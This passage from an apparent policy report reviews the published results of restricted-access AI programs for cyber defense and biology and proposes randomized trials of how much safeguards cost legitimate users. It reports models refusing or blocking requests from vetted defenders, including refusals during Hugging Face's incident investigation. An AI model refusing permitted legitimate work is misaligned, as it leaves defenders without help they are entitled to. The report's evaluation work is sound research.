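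Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May 22 update on the program's first weeks, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Mythos Preview also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic gave totals and examples rather than a figure for each partner, so readers can't tell how the least successful partners did. They also can't tell how many of the flaws the same teams would have found with a public model.

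The update contains one figure for customers outside the program. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, which then ran on the public model Opus 4.7, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with it. This figure can't be compared with the results for Glasswing partners, because Anthropic counted patches for these customers but discoveries for the partners, and it didn't say how many customers there were. The average would be about 42 patches per customer if there were 50 customers, but only about two if there were 1,000. Since August, Claude Security has scanned code with Mythos 5, so newer figures wouldn't describe the standard tier.

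Mozilla has come closest to comparing a public model with a restricted one. In a post quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Mozilla reported that a scan with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, and that one with an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. TagTeam's *Mozilla*, an excerpt from Ars Technica, notes that Firefox's technology chief gave no details about how severe the 271 bugs were.

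The second figure is about 12 times the first, and the same organization produced both within a few months. But Mythos Preview was also a much stronger model. If both scans took similar effort, the increase is mostly due to the stronger model, and the share due to safeguards is unknown.

The best-documented results come from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, not from members' work. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for November 2 listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of those valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some without that review, and knew of 629 patches. The totals combine results from the restricted Mythos models and other Claude models, so they can't show how much more the Mythos models found.

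Outsiders have checked some of these figures. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security vendor VulnCheck, counts 442 CVEs (entries in a public catalog of flaws) that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in the year. It also counts 217 fixes, based on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats that figure. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patches on the same date. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares VulnCheck's claims with the dashboard and concludes that some hold up, while others depend on a reading that Anthropic's figures don't support.

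A low number of patches doesn't necessarily mean the findings were poor. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, accepted no vulnerability reports in July.

VulnCheck also found about 1,650 duplicates, more than a fifth of the 7,349 entries in the ledger. It thinks they suggest that other people find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's findings are pending. If so, duplicates are a rare clue to what defenders would have found without Mythos, although some of those people may have had relaxed access too.

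Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published failures as well as successes. In May, Stenberg (2026) reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that a Mythos scan had found a single vulnerability. Sethi, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, quotes Stenberg's account of signing a contract for access that never arrived, after which someone with access offered to run the scan for him. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had, and called the excitement "primarily marketing".

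One scan of one program is weak evidence, especially if earlier tools had already found the easier flaws. The scan may also have missed some flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in curl's October release, and some of those were probably already in the code in May.

In November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects that sign up. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The scanner's accuracy was therefore 91% if any real bug counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Curl had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

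Stenberg compared these reports with others that curl received in 2026. Of the reports from OSS Scanner, 80% described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the others. He compared sources of reports, not access tiers, and he doesn't think Anthropic has officially said which model does the scanning.

OpenAI has named participants but published little about their results. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 organizations that had signed up to support TAC but gives no outcomes for any of them. Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorganChase and Palo Alto Networks were on the list and also took part in Glasswing. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities on a single day in May, compared with fewer than five in a typical month. If the company was using both developers'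 restricted models by then, its total can't show how much each developer's models contributed.

### What biologists have reported

Results from biology programs are even scarcer. When OpenAI launched GPT‑Rosalind, it named Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher and the Allen Institute as customers, but it published test scores and no results from those customers.

One test used unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. OpenAI compared the best of the model's ten submissions with 57 scores that human experts had earned earlier. The best submission ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th percentile at designing new ones. The comparison was with people, so it doesn't show how a standard-tier model would have done.

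Keeping only the best of ten attempts also inflates the model's result. If its submissions were as good as the experts', with each equally likely to land at any percentile, the best of ten would land at about the 91st percentile on average (10/11). A result at the 84th percentile is therefore compatible with a model whose typical design is no better than a typical expert's. The result would be more impressive if the ten submissions were nearly identical, or if the experts' scores were also the best of several attempts.

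Anthropic has published its own biology tests of Mythos, including the protein designs described earlier, but apparently no account of what LSVP members have done with relaxed access.

### Confidentiality and the change of May 2026

Some of the silence was contractual, because Glasswing partners' agreements originally included confidentiality terms, which Anthropic loosened in May 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, partners had asked for these terms before sharing sensitive findings, partly because they feared that attackers would target them. A company that announces 300 serious flaws before fixing them gives attackers a reason to look for those flaws.

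Anthropic said there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA" (nondisclosure agreement), only protections within the partners' contracts, though the difference hardly matters to an outsider. Under the new terms, partners could generally say they took part. They could also share findings, best practices, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, as long as they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly.

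Anthropic confirmed the change on May 18, the day Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, released a letter asking for it. According to American Banker, he argued that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about an urgent risk. A large hospital or utility with access to Mythos, for example, should be free to warn smaller ones that run the same systems. Gottheimer also urged OpenAI to make the same change to TAC. OpenAI had already said in April that it wanted participants to "share what they discover", but that announcement doesn't show what its contracts allowed.

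Financial regulators had similar concerns and had been privately pressing for findings to be shared outside the program, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so smaller banks depended on it or Anthropic to tell them about flaws in software the banks had in common.

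This episode was about threat findings, which differ from productivity data. A threat finding might be that a hospital's billing system lets strangers log in, and that version 4.2 fixes the problem. Productivity data might be that six testers spent 420 hours confirming 31 flaws, and that the model refused 12 of their 90 requests for exploits. Other hospitals urgently need the threat finding, while the productivity data would help a researcher estimate how much safeguards hinder legitimate users. The new terms may well allow partners to publish both, but a partner gains little from publishing productivity data, and Gottheimer's argument about urgent warnings doesn't apply to it.

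Outsiders could collect some data if they knew who the members were. For instance, they could compare how many security fixes members and similar companies outside the program publish. But when Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, it described their industries but didn't name the organizations.

### Other reasons for silence

Security researchers usually wait before publishing a flaw so that users have time to install a fix. In May, Anthropic described the convention as 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the wait for flaws the company reports from January 2027. Anthropic will aim to share details after 30 days if a flaw is serious and 45 days if it is not, or once a patch is out. It will generally hold back full technical details for 30 days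 after the patch.

These delays are a good reason to withhold details of a flaw, but not numbers. About a week before curl's October release, Stenberg published how many vulnerabilities it would fix and how severe the worst one was, but kept the details secret. A developer could similarly report how often it blocked exploit requests without describing any exploit.

Drug research can stay secret for years. A company that publishes a promising molecule too early helps its competitors and may lose the chance to patent it. Even a list of blocked questions could reveal which disease the company is working on. But Dyno's test shows that a company can let a developer use unpublished data and still publish the scores.

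Customers' privacy is another obstacle. A penetration tester's logs describe weaknesses in her clients' systems, and those clients haven't agreed to take part in a study. If a customer has zero data retention, nobody can later sort the refusals it received by task. The developer would have to count them as they happened, which it could do without keeping the text.

Developers also have a commercial interest in which results people see, and little reason to feature customers with disappointing results as prominently as those with good ones. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, a marketing page, features Mozilla's 271 fixes, praise from partners, and a customer that "resolves security threats 97% faster". That headline could mean that a ten-hour job now takes 18 minutes (97% less time) or about five hours (97% more speed).

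### How selective publication misleads

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published figure is accurate. Suppose relaxed access raises the output of 40 participants by 10% on average, with an SD of 30 points between participants, and only the ten with the largest gains publish their results. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best quarter average 1.27 SD above the mean:

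published average = 10 + 1.27 × 30 ≈ 48%.

If only the best quarter of 40 participants reported their results, readers would see an average gain in output of about 48%, nearly five times the true average. They wouldn't see results from the other 30, whose output fell by an average of 2.7%. A larger program wouldn't correct the exaggeration, because the best quarter of 4,000 participants would also report an average gain of about 48%. Even if the true average were zero, the best quarter would report an average gain of 38%.

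This bias could affect Anthropic's statement that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast, because "several" may mean a handful out of about 50. Its statement that most partners had found hundreds of serious flaws is less vulnerable, since it covers most of the group.

Selective publication can also understate the gains. A bank that finds thousands of serious flaws may not want to reveal how weak its software was, and a drug company has the most reason to hide its best candidate. If the ten participants with the largest gains stayed silent and the other 30 published, readers would see an average loss of 2.7% and might conclude that relaxed access was slightly harmful. An outsider who doesn't know who stayed silent, or why, can't tell whether the published average is too high or too low.

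### What outsiders would need

To judge a claim about the cost of safeguards, an outsider would need at least the following information.

| What to report | Why it matters | What developers or members have published |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Shows how selective the program is: admitting 100 of 110 applicants is very different from admitting 100 of 1,000 | Apparently nothing |
| Admissions and active users | Shows whom the results cover and who never used the access | Rounded totals of members |
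| Refusals by task | Shows which work the safeguards hinder | Averages over all users, and results of developers' tests |
| Outcomes, including failures | Prevents the best results from standing for everyone's | Totals and success stories, with full results for a few projects such as curl |
| The same figures for a comparison group | Shows what similar people achieve in the standard tier | Apparently nothing |

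The last row is the most important, and both groups would have to count in the same way over the same months. With the 45 curl reports, for example, different counting methods could give one group 41 successes and another five for identical work.

### Could developers release more safely?

Developers have a reasonable case for some secrecy. Very detailed refusal rates could show attackers which requests are most likely to get through. If a developer reported that it blocked 98% of requests for one kind of exploit and 40% for another, attackers would try the second. This objection is weaker for rates reported by broad category, because Anthropic already publishes which kinds of work each CVP tier allows.

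Aggregated statistics would protect most members but not those in very small groups. If a developer reports that two power companies found 60 flaws on average, the company that found 20 can work out that the other found 100. Developers could combine groups until each had, say, ten organizations, though a biology program with ten laboratories could then publish only one average. Developers should also report the spread, since a few very large gains can dominate an average.

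Readers would still have to trust the developer's calculations. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, written after the May update, Schneier complained that Anthropic was withholding details and in effect saying "trust us". He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had good reason to withhold details at the time, since many of the flaws had no patch yet, but Schneier could not check the claim without them.

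A trusted third party could check the records without publishing them. OpenAI has already given government AI institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom access to GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies helped found Akrites, a shared team that responds to security problems in open-source software. If competitors can entrust one team with unpatched flaws, they could probably entrust another with refusal counts. An analyst with both companies' records could also see which organizations had access to restricted models from both. But readers would have little reason to trust the analyst if a developer could veto publication of the findings.

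Delayed release could protect information that is only temporarily sensitive. Anthropic already uses a version of this for flaws in open-source software. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it adds a hash to a published ledger. The hash is a string of characters calculated from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, its hash stays in the ledger, so outsiders can count withdrawals.

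A developer could do the same with members' monthly results, publishing the hashes at once and the results a year later, so that outsiders could check whether any results were missing. It would have to add a long random string to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could hash every likely number of flaws until one matched.

A hash can't show that a result was true. Anthropic's ledger also covers only 7,349 of its 37,966 candidate flaws, and the commitment dates come from the company's own records, so a date can be earlier than the day its hash went online.

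Delay also makes results less useful, because developers often change their models and safeguards. If Anthropic waited a year to release results from June 2026, readers would learn in June 2027 how defenders fared with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had replaced twice by November 2026. That delay may be justified for unpatched flaws and drug candidates. It is harder to justify for the number of applicants or the share of exploit requests that a classifier blocked. Developers could publish those figures within weeks at little risk.

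## What design would turn an access program into a fair test?

A fair test needs two groups that differ only in which tier they use, and random assignment is the most reliable way to form them. Developers already decide who gets relaxed access and when, so they could randomize with small changes to how they admit people. No developer, research institute or funder appears to have announced such a study. The closest proposal is Wybitul's suggestion of partial rollouts, but it is only one sentence long and doesn't say how a developer should choose who gets access first.

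The table lists six possible designs, from strongest to weakest.

| Design | Whose gain it measures | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of admission | Approved applicants | The developer, and applicants who share their results |
| Random invitations | People who join only because of the invitation | The developer, or an outside body that offers help with applying |
| Alternating access | Staff of the organizations that take part | Mainly those organizations |
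| Re-running blocked requests | Anyone whose requests the safeguards block, including non-members | The developer and expert graders |
| Admission threshold | Applicants who barely pass or barely fail | The developer, which must keep records of rejected applicants |
| Dated rule changes and delays | Members whose access changes on a known date | The developer, for the dates of access |

### Random order of admission

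In early 2008, Oregon had enough money to add about 10,000 adults to a Medicaid program, which provides public health insurance to people with low incomes. The state took 89,824 names in five weeks and then drew lots (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012, *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*). Winners could apply for coverage. About 60% of them sent in the forms, and roughly half of those were ineligible, so only about 30% of winners enrolled. Over the following year, winners were about 25 percentage points more likely to have insurance than losers.

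To get the effect of insurance itself, the researchers in essence divided the difference between winners' and losers' outcomes by the difference in coverage:

effect of insurance = (winners' outcome − losers' outcome) / 0.25.

They estimated that insurance raised the probability of a hospital stay by 2.1 percentage points. That implies a gap of only about half a percentage point between all winners and all losers (2.1 × 0.25).

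Anthropic could do something similar with Red Team Access, where reviews have been running late. Every two weeks, it could shuffle the new applications and review them in that order. Everyone would eventually be reviewed, so researchers could compare only the applicants who pass. They couldn't do this in Oregon because the lottery's losers never had the chance to pass a review. Suppose relaxed access adds 4 findings a month and 30% of applicants pass. While the late half waits, the early half would lead by 1.2 findings a month across all applicants, but by 4.0 among those who pass. This works only if the wait doesn't affect reviewers' decisions or cause some applicants to give up.

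Anthropic gives qualified applicants Defense Access while they wait, so the comparison would measure only what Red Team Access adds to that tier. This would understate how much safeguards hinder legitimate users. The difference could still be large for attack testing, because Defense Access blocked most attempts in Anthropic's test of multistage attacks.

In Oregon's lottery, a whole household won if any member's name was drawn, so larger households had better odds and the researchers had to adjust for household size. A company could gain a similar advantage here by applying twice, because Anthropic accepts one application per account but treats a company's Claude account and its developer console account as separate organizations. Anthropic should therefore draw lots by company.

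Members' work can also affect the companies still waiting. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public vulnerability records to study Project Glasswing. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on member firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. If these researchers switched to companies in the waiting group, those companies would fix more flaws and the program would look less useful. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by counting only the flaws each company's own team finds.

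### Is it fair to make defenders wait?

When a developer has too few reviewers, some defenders have to wait no matter whose applications are reviewed first. Setting the order by lottery changes who waits but not how many, and it is arguably fairer than favoring those who heard about the program first. It also needn't weaken security, because every applicant still has to pass the same checks.

But some applicants need access more than others. A lottery could put a hospital's security team behind an online game company's. A developer can prevent this by admitting applicants with the most urgent needs first and drawing lots among the rest, but the study would then show nothing about the urgent cases.

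A developer that already has a queue can defend a lottery much more easily than one that makes approved teams wait purely for research. The teams might consent to the delay, but the people whose data they protect would have no say. Mosk's results suggest that waiting could do real harm. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of member firms' disclosed flaws within a month. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. That change came with a much stronger model, so looser safeguards alone would probably have a smaller effect.

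Any trial would also need an emergency clause that gives participants under attack relaxed access immediately. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated an intrusion in July 2026. Its team first tried leading commercial models, which refused requests containing the intruder's real commands and attack code. The team then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself, to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Researchers should still count participants who receive emergency access as members of their original group, because dropping companies under attack from only the waiting group would make the two groups differ.

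### Random invitations and help with applying

A developer doesn't have to make anyone wait if it randomizes encouragement instead of admission. Suppose researchers list 2,000 eligible security testers and invite a random half of them to apply. Of those invited, 60% join, compared with 20% of the rest. The invited half average 0.4 more findings a month. If the invitation matters only because it leads people to join, the extra 40% who joined must account for the whole difference:

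effect = 0.4 / (0.60 − 0.20) = 1.0 finding a month.

The 1.0 applies to people who join when invited and stay out otherwise. It doesn't describe the 20% who would join anyway or the 40% who stay out even when invited. This group is useful to a developer thinking of advertising its program or simplifying its forms, since those changes would bring in the same people.

The calculation goes wrong if the invitation helps people in another way. If the invitation came with a day of training that raised every invited tester's output by 0.1 findings, the difference would be 0.5 and the estimate 1.25. The calculation also assumes that the invitation doesn't put off anyone who would otherwise have joined.

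The invitation changes the tier of only 40% of those invited, so the study needs about six times (1 / 0.4²) as many people as one in which everyone invited changes tier. That is realistic for OpenAI's Daybreak, which has thousands of members. Anthropic's invite-only biology program is much smaller, but it suits the method because Anthropic could list the researchers it is willing to admit and invite them in random order.

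An outside body, such as a foundation, could run a version of this without the developer's cooperation. It might offer a random half of small testing firms help with their CVP applications, such as preparing a redacted test report or finding evidence that Anthropic can check independently. Anthropic would judge the applications as usual, and firms without help could still apply. The help wouldn't make a firm eligible if it lacks the required two certified testers, so the study wouldn't measure what such firms lose without access.

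### Alternating access within an organization

An organization can also switch the same people between tiers. In METR's first experiment with programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average. They defined each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it, so they couldn't split a job into smaller pieces once they knew AI was allowed. An in-house red team could similarly list its tests for the month and randomly assign each one to Mythos or Fable. The team wouldn't need Anthropic to change anything, because administrators can already turn on the CVP for some workspaces or roles and not others.

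The main assumption is that work in one tier doesn't help with work in the other. If a tester writes an exploit with Mythos on Monday and reuses it for a Fable task on Tuesday, the tiers will look more alike than they are. Choosing tests of unrelated systems reduces this problem.

Participants may also avoid the stricter condition. In its second experiment, METR found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose testers finish eight of ten Mythos tasks in an average of five hours, but only the four easiest of ten Fable tasks, in an average of four hours. Comparing only finished tasks would make Fable look faster. Researchers should record abandoned tasks as failures and count the hours spent on them.

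METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which should make people more willing to accept their random assignment. Another option it has considered is assigning each person to one condition for the whole study. That would give people less reason to hold back particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part, and the study would have less statistical power. Testers may object less to the standard tier than METR's programmers did to working without AI, since Fable is still a strong model.

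Members will usually notice which tier they are in, because a block reveals it. They might try harder in the relaxed tier or give up sooner in the standard one. Microsoft's Bono (2025) dealt with a similar problem in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, a trial in which 167 professional security analysts checked emails reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had sorted them. The agent let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the agent's ordering of the queue and 17% to analysts' use of its verdicts and explanations.

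Researchers can't hide a refusal the way Bono hid the sorting, but they can at least have experts grade the finished work without knowing the participant's access tier. They should also prefer confirmed findings to participants' impressions. Soon after Oregon's lottery, for example, winners reported better health although they hadn't yet used more health care. This improvement was about two-thirds as large as the one Finkelstein and colleagues measured a year later.

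People may also behave differently because they know someone is studying them. This cancels out in the comparison if it affects both tiers equally, but not if testers avoid sensitive requests in the relaxed tier because they think a researcher will read them. Most CVP members already have to let Anthropic retain their data, so a study that collected only counts and times would let others see little more than they already can.

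Organizations with too few comparable tasks could use a common set of exercises instead. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind that the research organization RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. RAND gave hacking exercises to 157 people, half of whom could use AI. Half of the AI users met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial can't show how much the refusals hindered them, because nobody used the same models with fewer safeguards. A third group could have supplied that comparison, but it would have had to consist of vetted professionals. The trial was about less skilled attackers, and nobody should give them a model with fewer safeguards.

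### Re-running blocked requests

A developer can also learn about people who never join a program by taking a random sample of requests that safeguards blocked in the standard tier and sending them to the relaxed configuration. Experts would then compare each new answer with what the user originally got. If a fallback model had answered the user, the experts wouldn't know which model wrote which answer.

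Suppose experts review 500 blocked requests and judge 400 of them legitimate. The relaxed model solves 280 of the 400 and the fallback model solves 180, a difference of 25 percentage points. If the safeguards block 20,000 legitimate requests a month, the relaxed model would solve about 5,000 more of them than the fallback model. Some of the people who made those requests will have found another solution, so fewer than 5,000 problems stayed unsolved. But the sample leaves out requests that people never made because they expected a refusal.

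The hardest step is deciding from the text alone which requests are legitimate. Sampling only from users with verified identities and employers would help, but would leave out many of the people this design is meant to reach. Long jobs are also hard to repeat, because when a classifier interrupts a model after six hours of work on a large program, the developer needs a copy of the files as they were at that moment.

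Re-running requests from unvetted people would create a collection of working exploits and possibly dangerous laboratory methods. A developer should leave out the most hazardous requests, run the rest on isolated systems and delete the answers after grading. It should also ask users for permission, because their requests may contain confidential code or unpublished research. The users who agree may not be typical, and the developer can't re-run requests from customers with zero data retention because it doesn't store them.

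New members could do part of this themselves. A company waiting for approval could save the requests that Fable blocks, then resubmit them once it has relaxed access. Nobody outside the company would need to see the requests.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a threshold

If a developer scored applicants from 0 to 100 and admitted everyone with at least 60, those with 59 and those with 60 would be almost equally qualified. A jump in output at the cutoff would probably come from access. Researchers call this design a regression discontinuity. It assumes that neither applicants nor reviewers can adjust a score to cross the cutoff, and it shows only what borderline members gain.

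Neither company publishes such a score, and Anthropic warns that meeting its listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval. Some of those requirements have exact limits. For example, small testing firms without stronger evidence must be at least a year old, and a bug bounty program counts as proof of an employer's security work only if it has paid researchers for at least 12 months.

These limits are still poor thresholds. A firm that is 11 months old can wait a month, or avoid the age rule with a recent credit for discovering a published flaw. Few firms would also be close to the age limit. If 300 small firms applied and their ages were spread evenly over ten years, only about ten would be within two months of their first anniversary.

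A developer willing to score applicants could get better evidence by combining the score with a lottery. It could admit everyone above 70, reject everyone below 50 and draw lots among those in between. That would avoid treating a score of 59 as meaningfully worse than 60, and the result would cover many more applicants.

### Using dated rule changes and delays

Rule changes can serve as natural experiments, as the June 2026 suspension did. Workspaces that still depend on API keys when Anthropic's rule of December 15, 2026 takes effect should lose Defense Access until they switch to another kind of login. Researchers could compare their output with that of workspaces that had already switched.

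The comparison would be weak. Anthropic announced the change in advance, so the workspaces that miss the deadline will mostly belong to less organized teams. Switching logins also takes time and can break automated scans, which would reduce output even if the safeguards made no difference. The deadline also falls just before the holidays in many countries.

Delays in review may be more useful. An organization that applies during a busy week waits longer, for reasons that may have little to do with its skill. Researchers should use the length of the queue on the day of application rather than the actual wait, because strong applications may get faster decisions. They would also have to check that busy weeks don't attract different applicants, as they might after news of a major attack.

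Mosk's study of Project Glasswing shows how much researchers can learn from a change in access with a known date, and what they can miss. It compares the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. Relative to those firms, members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk also compares members with other large firms outside China, but only through May, because the program expanded in June.

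Members' disclosures nearly doubled in March, a month before the public launch, because partners were already testing the model. A researcher who relied on the announced date would have counted part of the effect in the baseline. The study also can't separate the effect of looser safeguards from that of a stronger model. The partners' model scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while the best public Claude model scored 38.1. The CVP's new tiers would avoid this second problem, but researchers would need Anthropic to tell them who joined and when.

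### A protocol for security

Admitting applicants in random order suits Red Team Access because the program already has a queue. Anthropic could run the study with an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which commissioned RAND's trial.

Anthropic would admit urgent cases at once and randomly assign the other companies that applied, half to immediate review and half to review eight weeks later. If reviewers caught up sooner, they would review the second half early and the comparison would end then. Recruitment would continue until 120 companies had passed review. Each company would name ten testers before the random assignment. Both groups would use the same Mythos model with the same usage allowance, but the waiting group would use it through Defense Access.

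The main outcome would be the number of flaws each tester confirms per month on systems the company has permission to test. Independent experts would check a sample of these flaws without knowing which access tier the tester had. Because some companies' software has more flaws than others', every tester would also spend two days attacking the same practice network. Researchers would collect records from the three months before the trial, compare the groups for eight weeks, and follow them for eight more to see whether the waiting group had postponed blocked work. Under the earlier assumptions about group size, the study could detect a difference of about 40%, or a smaller one if the earlier records explain much of the variation between testers.

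The institute would publish its analysis plan before the draw, much as Finkelstein and colleagues published theirs before examining their outcomes. It would publish the results within 90 days of the study's end, whatever they showed. The results would include the number of applicants, rejections, dropouts, and blocks by type of task. Anthropic could withhold details of unpatched flaws but could not veto the figures. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that closing a model can make its defensive effect impossible to reproduce and dependent on the vendor's private choices. To reduce that problem, the institute would also release the practice network so other researchers could repeat that part of the study with other models.

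### A protocol for biology

A biology trial would have to work with fewer people, so each researcher should use both tiers. Forty researchers would each bring 12 half-day computer tasks from their current projects, and a random draw would assign six to each tier. Each researcher would do two tasks a week for six weeks. The tiers could be Anthropic's standard and relaxed biology access, or GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑Rosalind‑6.

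*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review mainly about misuse, recommends measuring several stages of laboratory work separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Doing so would also show where safeguards hinder legitimate biologists. Half the tasks should be troubleshooting, because Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 found the largest gap, about nine points, in correcting laboratory protocols. The rest should cover the other stages that a researcher can do at a computer.

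Two experts would score each result from 0 to 100 without knowing which tier it came from, and the researchers would record how long they spent on each task. If one person's scores typically vary by 25 points from task to task, the 240 troubleshooting tasks would be just enough to detect a nine-point difference. For six months afterward, the laboratories would report which plans they tried and whether those plans worked.

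A biosafety officer would review every task before the draw and exclude any that could make a pathogen more dangerous. A researcher who finished a task in the standard tier could then repeat it in the relaxed tier. She would lose a few days at most, so she would have little reason to hold back her most important work. Some participants should come from laboratories that can't currently apply, using supervised accounts at a partner institution. The review also recommends reporting results separately by type of user and level of expertise, though with 40 people those figures would be rough.

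An outside institute would register the plan in advance and publish the scores and times within 90 days of the last task, followed by the laboratory results. It would combine results across laboratories so that readers couldn't identify any one of them. A biosafety panel could remove hazardous methods from the report, but not scores. If the developer withdrew access early, the institute would publish the results collected by then.
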